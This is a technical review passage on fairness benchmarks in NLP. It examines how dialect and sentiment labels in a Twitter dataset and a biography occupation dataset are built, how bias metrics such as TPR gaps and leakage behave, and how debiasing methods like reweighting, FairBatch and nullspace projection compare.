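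Several papers call the label "race", but it measures race only indirectly. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African-Americans speak African American English, and not all of its speakers are African-American. In the ethics statement of *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe the race labels as dialect-based proxies rather than users' own reports. The users are also not a representative sample. Black, Hispanic and younger people were over-represented on Twitter in its early years, according to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), and the corpus includes only users who shared their location.

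The label is better supported as a measure of dialect. Checking the tweets by hand was impractical, so Blodgett and colleagues, one of whom works in a linguistics department, tested whether the model had rediscovered features that linguists already knew. They took 31 spellings that reflect African American pronunciation. Thirty of them were at least as frequent in the African-American list as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as frequent. They also searched for three grammatical constructions:

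| Construction | Example | How many times as common in the African-American collection as in the white one |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | I be tripping | 11.9 |
| Future "gone" or "gon" | Then she gon be single | 14.3 |
| Completed "done" | I done laughed so hard | 8.7 |

These results show that the collection as a whole contains far more African American English than the white one, but not how many individual tweets are labelled correctly. All three constructions become more common as a tweet's score rises to about 70 to 80%, then less common above that. Blodgett and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. This is awkward for the benchmark if the 80% cut-off applies to individual tweets, because it then selects tweets from above the peak, where a few distinctive words can produce a high score without any distinctive grammar.

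Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, tested the original dialect classifier against the labels in the corpus. It identified 64% of the tweets labelled African American English and rejected 77% of the others. DeBERTa, a more recent language model that they trained on the corpus, averaged 78% over the two groups. The original classifier's results probably differ from the labels because the labels also draw on the tweet author's location, whereas a classifier given a single new text has only the words. Since the labels were themselves assigned automatically, the test measures consistency with them and cannot show whether a linguist or the tweet's author would agree with them.

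The label for the second group of tweets is less well defined. Blodgett and colleagues call them "white-aligned", which describes the neighbourhoods and vocabulary behind the score. The benchmark renamed this group "Standard American English", although much of it isn't standard. Of the words most strongly associated with the white list, 58.2% were missing from a dictionary of over 600,000 words, compared with 79.1% for the African-American list. Spliethöver and colleagues describe these tweets only as not African American English, because some may be in other dialects.

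The label also reflects what people write about. Elazar and Goldberg list tweets whose group was still easy to recognise after they had trained a network to hide it. The African American English examples include "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house", which have distinctive spelling or grammar. The Standard American English examples include "I want to be tan again", "I wish I was still in Spain" and "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours". The clues in these are sunbathing, foreign travel and school, which may reflect the writer's skin colour, income or age, since nothing in the grammar identifies a dialect. Subject matter affects the label because the labelling model is designed so that any word more common in some neighbourhoods than in others changes the score. To hide the label completely, a debiasing method would therefore have to remove some of a tweet's subject matter as well as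 its dialect.

In other datasets the dialect label overlaps heavily with judgements of offensiveness. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) applied the same model, with a cut-off of 80% for each tweet, to two collections of tweets annotated for toxicity. Of the tweets that the model marked as African American English, annotators had called 97% toxic in one collection and 71% in the other. Annotator bias probably explains part of this, since Xia and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to call harmless tweets abusive if the tweets are in African American English. The dialect model may also contribute. Blodgett and colleagues mention disguised spellings of swear words among those typical of the African-American list, so swearing could make the model more likely to apply the label, whoever wrote the tweet.

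### What the sentiment label measures

Another problem is that the emoji labels are comparable across dialects only if both groups use the emojis in the same way. Elazar and Goldberg note that some emoji use correlates strongly with the protected attributes. This could mean that one group expresses certain moods more often, or that the groups use different emojis for the same mood. If a crying face more often means helpless laughter in one dialect than in the other, the "sad" label does not mean the same thing in both.

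Such a difference could create a TPR gap without any confound. Suppose a classifier judges every writer's mood correctly, but 10% of the tweets labelled happy in one dialect, and 25% in the other, come from sad people using the emoji ironically. The classifier would call those tweets sad and be marked wrong. Its TPR for "happy" would be 90% in the first dialect and 75% in the second, a gap of 0.15. These percentages are invented, but the gap is similar to the average gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 that Han and colleagues found when they trained on tweets with no link between dialect and sentiment.

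Language tools may also handle one dialect less well. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a widely used language identifier, classified 13.2% of the tweets in the African-American collection as not English, compared with 7.6% in the white one. They read 300 tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own identifier had not recognised as English, and only three were clearly in another language. SyntaxNet, a program that analyses sentence structure, correctly identified 64.0% of the grammatical relations they checked in the African-American tweets and 80.4% in the white ones. These programs are a decade old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they suggest a second reason why a classifier built on an older encoder might have a gap even after training on equal cells.

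Some emojis may have influenced both the sentiment and dialect labels. Blodgett and colleagues mention removing emojis for the language-identification test, but they don't mention doing so before fitting the dialect model. If the model counted emojis as words, an emoji that caused a tweet to be labeled "happy" may also have helped cause it to be labeled "African American English". Deleting the emoji from the text afterwards would not undo its effect on the labels.

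### What DeepMoji encodes

In most of the older experiments on these tweets, the classifier gets its text representations from DeepMoji rather than learning them from the benchmark. DeepMoji is a 2017 encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis best suits a text. Shen and colleagues, for example, keep DeepMoji fixed and train only a small network on top of it.

The DeepMoji encoder was trained to predict emojis, and the benchmark's sentiment labels are emojis sorted into two groups. This gives DeepMoji an advantage over encoders trained on other material, so high accuracy on the benchmark is weak evidence that the same setup would recognise sentiment in other text, such as product reviews.

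DeepMoji's representations also encode dialect. When Elazar and Goldberg trained a new classifier on them, it recovered the dialect label for 84.7% of tweets, slightly more than the 83.9% achieved by the network they had trained directly on dialect. For gender and age in the other collection, the figures were about 67%. Elazar and Goldberg do not find this surprising, because these attributes correlate with emoji use. If the two groups use different emojis, an encoder that tracks dialect will predict emojis better.

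DeepMoji's representation already encodes dialect before anyone trains a classifier on the skewed tweets, because the encoder learned it from other data. The confound in the training set only makes dialect useful to the final classifier for predicting sentiment. The amount of dialect information a researcher has to remove from DeepMoji's output is therefore the same whether the benchmark's cells are equal or skewed.

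### Different datasets under one name

The composition of this benchmark varies between papers, although they refer to it as if it were a single dataset. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, train on only 10,000 tweets and vary the dialect ratio from 0.5 to 0.8. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a balanced set of 176,000 tweets. They attribute it to "the DeepMoji corpus", which confuses the encoder with the source of the tweets. The original version's 166,000 and 10,000 tweets add up to the same total, so they probably used the same tweets with a new split. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a version that isn't balanced in either label, and Simai and colleagues report the same percentages for theirs.

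| Source | Name | Data | Accuracy of always guessing the more common dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg | DIAL | 166,000 training tweets, balanced or 80/20 | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | Moji | 100,000 training tweets, 80/20 | 50% |
| Shao and colleagues | none | 10,000 training tweets, from balanced to 80/20 | 50% on the test set |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | DIAL | about 160,000 training tweets, balanced | 50% |
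| Akbari and colleagues; Simai and colleagues | DIAL-Sentiment | 54.57% happy, 36.93% African American English | 63.07% |

Even within one paper, Akbari and colleagues use the name DIAL-Sentiment for two datasets. They use the unbalanced version for most of their experiments. For one experiment, they change the proportions so that up to 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English.

The last column of the table matters most for leakage. The original 64.5% leakage, measured on equal cells, is 14.5 points better than guessing, but the same figure on the unbalanced version would be only 1.4 points better. Akbari and colleagues allow for this by defining chance as the share of the larger group, so the figures within their paper are consistent. However, a reader who compares them with figures from a balanced version could mistake 63%, which means complete erasure on the unbalanced version,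 for a substantial leak.

Subtracting chance from each score does not solve the problem. For example, a probe that recognises 80% of the tweets in Standard American English and 60% of those in African American English would be 70% accurate on balanced data, or 20 points above chance. On the unbalanced version, the same probe would be 72.6% accurate on the same kind of tweets, but only 9.5 points above chance.

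Sentiment scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Elazar and Goldberg's recurrent network reached 79.5% after training on the 80/20 version, while Shen and colleagues' DeepMoji classifier reached 72.1% after ordinary training with the same skew. The DeepMoji classifier was tested on a balanced set, where relying on dialect doesn't help, whereas the recurrent network was almost certainly tested on tweets with the same skew as its training data. The lower score therefore doesn't show that DeepMoji is the worse encoder.

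For the unbalanced version, the published percentages give the share of happy tweets and the share in African American English, but not the share for each combination of sentiment and dialect, so they don't show how strong the confound is. If the two labels were independent, about 20% of all tweets would be happy and in African American English. The same totals would also be possible if every tweet in African American English were happy, or if none were.

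## How bias is scored, and what the test set does to the score

A classifier has one TPR gap for each main-task label, so it has two on the tweets and 28 on the biographies. To rank methods, researchers combine the gaps into one number and report it alongside accuracy or leakage. Combining them always loses some information, and the number also depends on which texts are in the test set.

### The root-mean-square gap

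Romanov and colleagues introduced the usual summary for the biographies. They square the gap for each of the C classes, average the squares and take the square root:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y}\mathrm{Gap}_{z,y}^{2}}$$

If a tweet classifier has a gap of 0.3 for "happy" and 0.1 for "sad", the root mean square is √((0.09 + 0.01)/2), or about 0.22. The plain average would be 0.2. Romanov and colleagues preferred the root mean square because it gives more weight to large gaps, which they cared more about reducing. Many later papers report "fairness", which is one minus this number, so a gap of 0.22 becomes a fairness of 78%.

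Squaring removes the sign, so the score does not show which group the classifier serves worse. A moderate score can also hide one very large gap. The classifier that Romanov and colleagues trained on full biographies had a root-mean-square gap of 0.173, but its gap for one occupation was 0.511. That occupation accounts for about 31% of the sum of squares. If its gap closed and nothing else changed, the score would fall to about 0.14.

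*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists nine ways of comparing groups within a class and three ways of combining the classes. Many of them are versions of one formula, which raises the values to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. Whoever chooses p decides how much more a large gap matters than a small one. For gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.2 when p is 1, 0.22 when p is 2, and 0.3, the maximum, as p goes to infinity.

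Papers also use the same name for different calculations. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) adds up the distances between each group's TPR and the overall TPR of the class. With two groups, the sum equals the ordinary gap. For the biographies, however, the paper uses four groups, combining gender with an economic status inferred from the person's country. If a classifier recognises 90% of men and 60% of women, regardless of economic status, the ordinary gap between men and women is 0.3, but the four distances add up to 0.6.

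This probably explains much of a large difference between published results. The 2022 paper reports a gap of about 0.44 for a classifier trained in the ordinary way on BERT representations. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which compared only women and men, reports 0.184 for a similar classifier with almost the same accuracy.

A TPR gap also does not count people whom the classifier wrongly assigns to an occupation. Jourdan therefore measured precision too, which for surgeons is the share of people labelled as surgeons who are surgeons. Neutralising the gender words in the biographies led the classifiers to label more women as surgeons. Both gaps had favoured men before the change. Afterwards, the TPR gap was smaller but the precision gap was larger.

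### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier can have a small gap because it serves both groups badly. Worst-group accuracy guards against this by taking the lowest value over all cells:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,z}\,\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y}$$

All texts in a cell have the same correct label, so the accuracy within a cell is its TPR. Here are three invented tweet classifiers, with their accuracy in each cell:

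| | Happy, African American English | Happy, Standard American English | Sad, African American English | Sad, Standard American English | Root-mean-square gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% | 0.25 | 60% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| C | 85% | 70% | 70% | 85% | 0.15 | 70% |

B has the smallest gap, although C is more accurate in every cell. C ranks first on worst-group accuracy. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues connect this kind of score to the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off group does.

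The score depends only on the worst cell, so A and B score the same even though A does better in three cells and no worse in the fourth. It is also sensitive to noise, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If two cells both have a true accuracy of 50%, measured with a standard error of 8 points, the lower estimate will average about 45.5%. The biographies have 56 cells, some of them very small, which makes the problem worse.

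### Leakage and its floor

Leakage, the accuracy of a new probe at recovering the protected attribute, can look like a sign of bias whenever it exceeds 50%. But where label and attribute are correlated, the label alone gives some of the attribute away. Guessing the more common group in each class is right with probability

$$\sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_{z} P(z \mid y)$$

If the correct label can be read perfectly from a representation, leakage cannot be lower than 50% on tweets with equal cells, 80% on tweets with the 80/20 skew, and Jourdan's 62% on the biographies.

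Jourdan could predict gender with 96% accuracy from the representations of an occupation classifier built on RoBERTa. The excess is 34 points when measured from the floor of 62%, rather than the 46 points it would be if measured from 50%.

Ravfogel and colleagues call an attribute "guarded" if no classifier of a given type can predict it more accurately than always guessing the larger group. On the biographies, always guessing "male" is right about 54% of the time. If gender were guarded against every possible classifier, the representation could not reliably indicate that someone is a nurse. About 91% of nurses are women, so a classifier could beat 54% by guessing "female" for nurses and "male" otherwise.

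Changing the data used to train and test the probe can lower the floor. Elazar and Goldberg used balanced tweets for the probe even when the sentiment classifier had been trained on skewed ones, because otherwise the probe could predict the protected attribute well just by learning to predict sentiment. The equivalent for the biographies is to use equal numbers of women and men within each occupation. The floor is then 50%, and any accuracy above that comes from information about gender beyond what can be inferred from the occupation.

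Leakage can also be low when a problem remains. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unrecoverable across the whole dataset but still recoverable among nurses alone. For example, a feature might be high for female nurses and male surgeons, and low for male nurses and female surgeons. The feature could be useless to a linear probe trained on both occupations together, because its relationship to gender reverses between them.

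### Skewed and balanced test sets

The composition of the test set affects accuracy too. Changing the cell sizes leaves the TPRs the same on average, but overall accuracy weights each cell by its size. On the tweets, the effect has a simple form. Let s be the share of each sentiment class that is in its more common dialect, and let g be the average of the two TPR gaps, each counted as positive if it favours that dialect. Then

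$$\text{accuracy on skewed test} = \text{accuracy on equal cells} + \left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) g$$

At s = 0.8, a classifier gains 0.3 percentage points of accuracy for every percentage point of gap in the direction of the shortcut. The dialect-only classifier has the largest possible gap, 100 percentage points, in both classes, so it gains 30 percentage points of accuracy.

The formula also reconciles two published results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues trained a DeepMoji classifier on tweets with the 80/20 skew and tested it on equal cells, where its accuracy was 72.5% and its root-mean-square gap was 0.39. If both gaps are about that size and in the direction of the shortcut, the classifier would score about 84% on a test set with that skew. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a similar DeepMoji classifier's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% as they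 increased the skew, which suggests that they tested on tweets with the same skew as the training data.

The test set can also change how well a debiasing method appears to perform. Iterative nullspace projection removes the directions in a representation that linear classifiers use to predict the protected attribute. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it at the 80/20 skew, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15. When Han and colleagues tested it on equal cells, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.5% to 73.2%, and the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.18.

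By the formula above, the two classifiers in "Null It Out" would score roughly 70.5% and 62.5% on equal cells. About half of the 17-point loss would therefore come from losing a shortcut that raised accuracy on the test set. The other half must have another cause. The projection may also have removed information about sentiment.

All eight debiasing methods that Han and colleagues tried on the tweets improved accuracy on a balanced test set, in which all cells are the same size. The shortcut that models had learned in ordinary training lowers accuracy on such a test set, so these gains do not show that debiasing generally preserves accuracy.

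The test set usually keeps the biographies' natural gender proportions, so gender remains a useful cue for predicting occupation. With BERT representations, nullspace projection roughly halved the gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the classifier could no longer use gender to distinguish occupations such as surgeon and physician. The rest may have been lost because the projection also removed information about the occupations themselves. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two losses.

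Romanov and colleagues report a "balanced TPR", which averages the TPRs of the 28 occupations. This stops professors from dominating the score and gives rappers about ten times the weight they have in ordinary accuracy. But it doesn't change the proportions of women and men within each occupation, so a classifier can still score higher by using gender. A test set with the same number of biographies for each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender would remove that advantage, but the smallest combination would limit it to about 1,900 of the 99,069 biographies in the test split.

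### Noise in small cells

That smallest cell is female rappers. There are 88 in the training data, so a test split with the same proportions has about 34. If the classifier's true TPR for them is 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{34}} \approx 0.08$$

The measured TPR could easily be 60% or 80% by chance. For professors, with more than 13,000 test biographies for each gender, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.005. Yet the root-mean-square gap weights rappers and professors equally, at one twenty-eighth each.

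Because the gaps are squared, noise raises the score instead of cancelling out. Suppose a classifier recognised exactly 70% of people in every cell, so that all its true gaps were zero. With the cell sizes of the full test split, sampling noise alone would give it a root-mean-square gap of about 0.04. On a test set of 10,000 biographies, the gap would be about 0.12, more than the 0.095 that Ravfogel and colleagues measured on the full split after debiasing. A researcher who tests on a small sample may therefore find a gap where none exists, or miss a real improvement.

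Jourdan observed this instability by drawing 50 samples of the biographies at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000, and training a separate DistilBERT classifier on each sample. Each classifier was tested on 30% of its sample, so the smallest samples had only about 15 female surgeons to test on. In samples of 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, most of the gaps for surgeons favoured men but some favoured women, so anyone who trained a single classifier on a sample that small could have reported a bias in the wrong direction.

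Jourdan recommends reporting the variance over repeated runs and, for small samples, a measure of demographic parity, which varied less. But demographic parity measures a different property, and even a perfect classifier would violate it on these data. Jourdan acknowledges that choosing a metric according to sample size may be inappropriate.

Weighting each occupation by its size would reduce the noise in a TPR summary. But the score would then barely reflect results for rappers, who are 0.35% of the biographies, or for several other occupations with strong gender imbalances.

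### Distance to the optimum

To compare methods on accuracy and fairness together, Han and colleagues plot each classifier as a point and measure how far it is from a perfect one. With both scores in per cent, the distance to the optimum is

$$\sqrt{(100 - \text{accuracy})^2 + (100 - \text{fairness})^2}$$

and lower is better. One of their examples has scores of 63.38 and 85.18, which give √(36.62² + 14.82²) = 39.5. It comes from a task of predicting how positive Facebook posts are, where a correlation with human ratings takes the place of accuracy. The formula accepts any two scores, whatever they measure.

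Very different classifiers can be the same distance from the optimum. One with 90% accuracy and 60% fairness is as far away as one with 60% accuracy and 90% fairness. On the balanced tweets, a program that always answered "happy" would have 50% accuracy and 100% fairness, a distance of 50. Ordinary training gave a distance of 47.9, which is only slightly better.

Squaring also gives more weight to whichever score is further from 100. In the 2022 paper on adversarial learning, FairBatch, a resampling method, reached 74.2% accuracy and 90.5% fairness on the tweets, while a method with several adversaries reached 72.4% and 95.9%. FairBatch had the smaller distance, 27.5 against 27.9, because its 1.8-point lead in accuracy outweighed its 5.4-point deficit in fairness. A user who valued a point of accuracy and a point of fairness equally would have preferred the other method.

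The choice of optimum also affects which classifier scores better. No classifier reaches 100% accuracy on tweets whose words leave the mood unclear, so one could reasonably set the optimum at the best accuracy anyone has achieved. In an invented example, one classifier has 81% accuracy and 60% fairness, and another has 66% accuracy and 70% fairness. The first is closer to an optimum of 100% on both measures (a distance of 44 versus 45), but the second is closer if the optimum is 82% accuracy and 100% fairness (34 versus 40).

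### Choosing which model to report

Most debiasing methods have a setting for their strength, such as the number of directions to remove. Each value of the setting produces a different classifier, so each method has a curve of accuracy against fairness. Papers usually report one point on the curve, and they use different rules to choose it on the development set.

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on the biographies, again with four groups. They compared nullspace projection with three forms of adversarial training, in which the encoder learns to defeat a classifier that is trying to recover the protected attribute. One form uses a single adversary, another uses several diverse adversaries, and another gives the adversary the main-task label as well. The table shows the distance to the optimum under four of their seven selection rules:

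| Rule for choosing the model | Nullspace projection | Single adversary | Diverse adversaries | Adversary with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness with at most 10 points of accuracy lost | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Smallest distance to the optimum | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |

Each of the four methods wins under one of the rules, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule, without changing the classifiers. When fairness is the only criterion, nullspace projection has a distance of 70.2, almost exactly that of a program that always answered "professor", which would have 30% accuracy and no gap.

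A small change to the rule for selecting a model can reverse a ranking. On the tweets, Han and colleagues compared diverse adversaries that had access to the label with a single adversary that also had it. When they chose the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy, the diverse adversaries did better, with a distance of 27.9 against 30.1 (lower is better). When they allowed a 10% loss, the diverse adversaries did worse, at 36.0 against 32.8. The larger allowance did not make them fairer on the test set, because the model that looked fairest on the development set did not keep its advantage. Their accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

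*Fair Enough* proposes measuring the area under the whole curve to avoid the choice. On this measure, diverse adversaries score slightly better than the adversary with the label, at 44.5 against 44.0 (higher is better). The area includes performance at debiasing strengths that nobody would deploy, so the paper also offers a version restricted to an acceptable range of accuracy or fairness, but someone still has to choose that range.

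Neither version corrects for unequal tuning. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, adversarial training had 60 trials to find a good strength, while simple reweighting of the training data had no strength to tune. More trials give a method more chances to produce a good point on its curve, or one that looks good on the development set by luck.

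## Varying the imbalance and correcting for it by reweighting

Most tests of debiasing methods use one fixed imbalance, such as the 80/20 skew in the tweets or the natural gender proportions in the biographies, but a method that does well at one setting may do badly at another. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han and colleagues trained classifiers on many different mixes of labels and groups. They compared ordinary training with eight debiasing methods, five of which correct the imbalance by changing which examples the classifier trains on or how much each one counts.

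### Setting the imbalance with one number

The biographies have 56 cells, too many to vary one at a time. Han and colleagues control them all with a single number, a:

$$P'(y,z) = (1-a)\,P(y,z) + a\,Q(y,z)$$

P is each cell's original share of the data, Q is its share in a balanced target, and P′ is its share in the new training set. The data keep their original proportions at a = 0 and match the target at a = 1. When a is above 1, they overshoot the target, so common combinations become rare. The researchers build the dataset by drawing the required number of texts from each cell with replacement, so one text can appear several times.

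They use two targets. The first balances the groups within each class without changing the class sizes. About 90% of nurses are women, so the share of women among nurses is 0.9 at a = 0, 0.5 at a = 1 and (1 − 2) × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 at a = 2. With two groups, a = 2 always swaps their shares.

The second target makes all cells equal, with 1/56 of the biographies or a quarter of the tweets in each. The two targets are the same on the standard tweets, because happy and sad tweets are already equally common. The second target can produce negative shares on the biographies when a exceeds 1. Han and colleagues set these to zero and rescale the rest.

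Increasing a eventually removes all professors from the training data. Male professors are 16.4% of the training biographies, and by the formula their share reaches zero at a ≈ 1.12. The share of female professors reaches zero at about 1.15. Professors make up 30% of the test set, so much of the accuracy lost above a ≈ 1.15 has nothing to do with gender.

### Discarding examples or weighting them

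Downsampling discards texts from the larger cells. In the tweets with the 80/20 skew, the smallest cell has 10,000 tweets, so cutting every cell to that size leaves 40,000 of the 100,000 tweets.

Reweighting keeps every text but multiplies its error by a weight during training. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives the usual formula:

$$w(y,z) = \frac{P_{\text{expected}}(y,z)}{P_{\text{observed}}(y,z)}$$

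A cell's expected share is the fraction of the data it would hold if label and group were independent. For the tweets it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so each tweet in a large cell gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and each tweet in a small cell gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Every cell then has the same total weight as 25,000 unweighted tweets, so the shortcut no longer helps the model. Uneven weights reduce precision somewhat. By the standard formula for weighted averages, the 100,000 weighted tweets give about as much precision as 64,000 equally weighted ones, which is more than the 40,000 that downsampling keeps.

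On the biographies, much depends on what the researcher chooses to balance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared three choices, using BERT as a fixed encoder:

| What they balanced | Method | Training biographies | Accuracy | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training | 257,000 | 82.3% | 0.160 |
| Gender overall | Downsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 0.159 |
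| Gender overall | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 0.156 |
| Gender within each occupation | Downsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 0.097 |
| Gender within each occupation | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 0.139 |
| All 56 cells | Downsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 0.109 |
| All 56 cells | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 0.074 |

Balancing gender overall has almost no effect, because women are already 46% of the dataset and most nurses are still women afterward. Downsampling all 56 combinations of occupation and gender to the size of the smallest, the 88 female rappers, leaves about 5,000 examples. Reweighting the combinations to be equal instead gives each female rapper almost 480 times the weight of a male professor. This reweighting more than halves the gap but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, partly because the test set keeps the natural occupation sizes.

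Downsampling leaves only 37,000 biographies because this version balances gender while also preserving the relative sizes of the occupations. Only 7.1% of dietitians are men, so a balanced set can keep at most 14.3% of dietitians, and every other occupation has to shrink to 14.3% as well. Balancing gender alone, by trimming the more common gender in each occupation, would keep about 192,000 biographies, so most of the loss comes from preserving the occupation sizes.

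Downsampling within occupations nevertheless gave higher accuracy and a smaller gap than reweighting, with a seventh of the data. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that resampling works better than reweighting when a network learns from small random batches, although the two are statistically equivalent. A few heavily weighted examples can make individual training steps erratic.

### Adjusting the balance during training

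Downsampling and reweighting fix the proportions in advance, whereas fair batch selection changes them as the classifier learns. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) starts with batches that have the same proportions as the data. After each pass through the data, it compares the classifier's average loss (its training error) for the two groups in each class and slightly raises the sampling rate of the group with the higher loss. With several classes, each update changes the sampling rates only in the class with the largest difference in loss.

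Happy tweets, for example, make up half of each batch. At first, 40% of the batch is happy tweets in African American English and 10% is happy tweets in Standard American English. If the classifier does worse on the Standard American English group, a step of one percentage point changes these shares to 39% and 11%. The adjustment aims for equal losses rather than equal numbers, so the shares need not end up at 25% each. Roh and colleagues prove that the procedure gets within one step of the best setting when there is a single gap to correct and the losses satisfy certain convexity conditions. Neural networks generally don't satisfy these conditions, so the evidence that the procedure works for the classifiers discussed here is experimental.

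Shen and colleagues instead add a penalty for unequal losses to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{y}\sum_{z}\left|\mathcal{L}_{y,z} - \mathcal{L}_{y}\right|$$

Here ℒ is the average loss over all examples, ℒ<sub>y</sub> the average within a class, ℒ<sub>y,z</sub> the average within a cell and λ the strength of the penalty. This class-wise version brings the losses of the two groups in a class closer together. A global version compares each cell's average loss with ℒ instead of ℒ<sub>y</sub>, which also evens out the losses of different classes.

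With two groups, the class-wise penalty reweights the cells according to the classifier's current errors. In each class, it adds λ to the weight of the cell with the higher loss and subtracts λ from the weight of the other. Suppose the classifier does worse on the small cells of the skewed tweets, whose weights start at 0.1, than on the large cells, whose weights start at 0.4. With λ = 0.15, all four weights become 0.25, as in ordinary reweighting. With λ = 0.5, the small cells get 0.6 and the large ones −0.1, so training temporarily makes the classifier worse on the large cells. The adjustments switch whenever the other group has the higher loss.

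Shen and colleagues show that equal losses roughly correspond to equal TPRs, because the loss in a cell is the average −log probability that the classifier gives the correct label. But groups with nearly equal losses can still have different TPRs. If a tweet classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 for everyone in one group, that group's TPR is 100% and its loss is about 0.51. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for 80% of the other group and 0.12 for the rest, the loss is again about 0.51, but the TPR is only 80%.

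They compared these methods on both datasets:

| Method | Accuracy, tweets | Gap, tweets | Accuracy, biographies | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 0.402 | 82.2% | 0.167 |
| Downsampling | 76.2% | 0.150 | 78.5% | 0.092 |
| Reweighting | 76.2% | 0.147 | 76.2% | 0.086 |
| Fair batch selection | 75.8% | 0.154 | 81.8% | 0.108 |
| Class-wise penalty | 75.0% | 0.108 | 81.5% | 0.128 |
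| Global penalty | 75.2% | 0.115 | 81.7% | 0.127 |

The penalties reduce the gap most on the tweets. Downsampling and reweighting reduce it most on the biographies, but they lower accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Fair batch selection achieves most of that reduction while lowering accuracy by 0.4 points.

Shen and colleagues also tested the two halves of the class-wise penalty separately. On the biographies, raising only the weight of the worse-served group gave a gap of 0.090, smaller than with the full penalty. Lowering only the weight of the better-served group gave a gap of 0.192, larger than with ordinary training. On the tweets, the full penalty did better than either half.

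### When a cell is nearly or wholly empty

If one of the four tweet cells contains only ten of the 100,000 tweets, downsampling to equal cells leaves 40 tweets in total. Reweighting instead gives each of the ten a weight of 2,500. About 90% of batches of 1,024 tweets will then include none of them, and in most of the others one of the ten will dominate the training step. Copying the ten tweets thousands of times adds no new wording, so the network can memorise them without learning what sad or happy tweets in that dialect have in common.

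If the cell is empty, downsampling leaves no data and the formula for the weights divides by zero. Fair batch selection has no examples from it to sample, and the penalties can't be computed because the cell has no loss to compare.

Han and colleagues ran into these limits. Fair batch selection stopped with an error when a batch had no example from a cell it needed, so they have no results for it on the biographies at a = 1.75 and a = 2 with the equal-cell target. Penalties computed on batches can also run into missing cells, even when the full dataset has examples in every cell. In an experiment with a different fairness penalty, *fairret* (2023) reports that the average penalty over batches of about 1,024 examples closely matched the value for the full data, but became mostly meaningless with very small batches. Even 1,024 examples are too few for the rarest biographies, since about 70%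 of batches of that size contain no female rapper at natural proportions.

Adding protected attributes makes small cells more likely. Combining gender with a binary economic status splits the same biographies into 112 cells instead of 56.

### Eight methods and three tasks

For the classification tasks in the systematic evaluation, Han and colleagues trained a small network on top of fixed encoders (DeepMoji for the tweets and BERT for the biographies). They varied the training data but not the test set, and chose each method's settings by distance to the optimum on development data. Alongside the five methods above, they tested three that try to remove information about the protected attribute from the representation: adversarial training with one adversary, adversarial training with several diverse adversaries, and nullspace projection.

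On tweets with the standard 80/20 skew, most methods ended up close together:

| Method | Accuracy | Root-mean-square gap | Distance to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.5% | 0.392 | 47.9 |
| Downsampling | 75.9% | 0.131 | 27.4 |
| Reweighting | 76.0% | 0.138 | 27.7 |
| Fair batch selection | 75.0% | 0.095 | 26.8 |
| Class-wise penalty | 75.1% | 0.093 | 26.6 |
| Global penalty | 75.6% | 0.102 | 26.4 |
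| One adversary | 75.1% | 0.096 | 26.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.7% | 0.101 | 26.3 |
| Nullspace projection | 73.2% | 0.180 | 32.3 |

Downsampling and reweighting, which have no strength to tune, come within 1.4 points of the best distance. The evaluation then varied the mix of tweets in four ways:

| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
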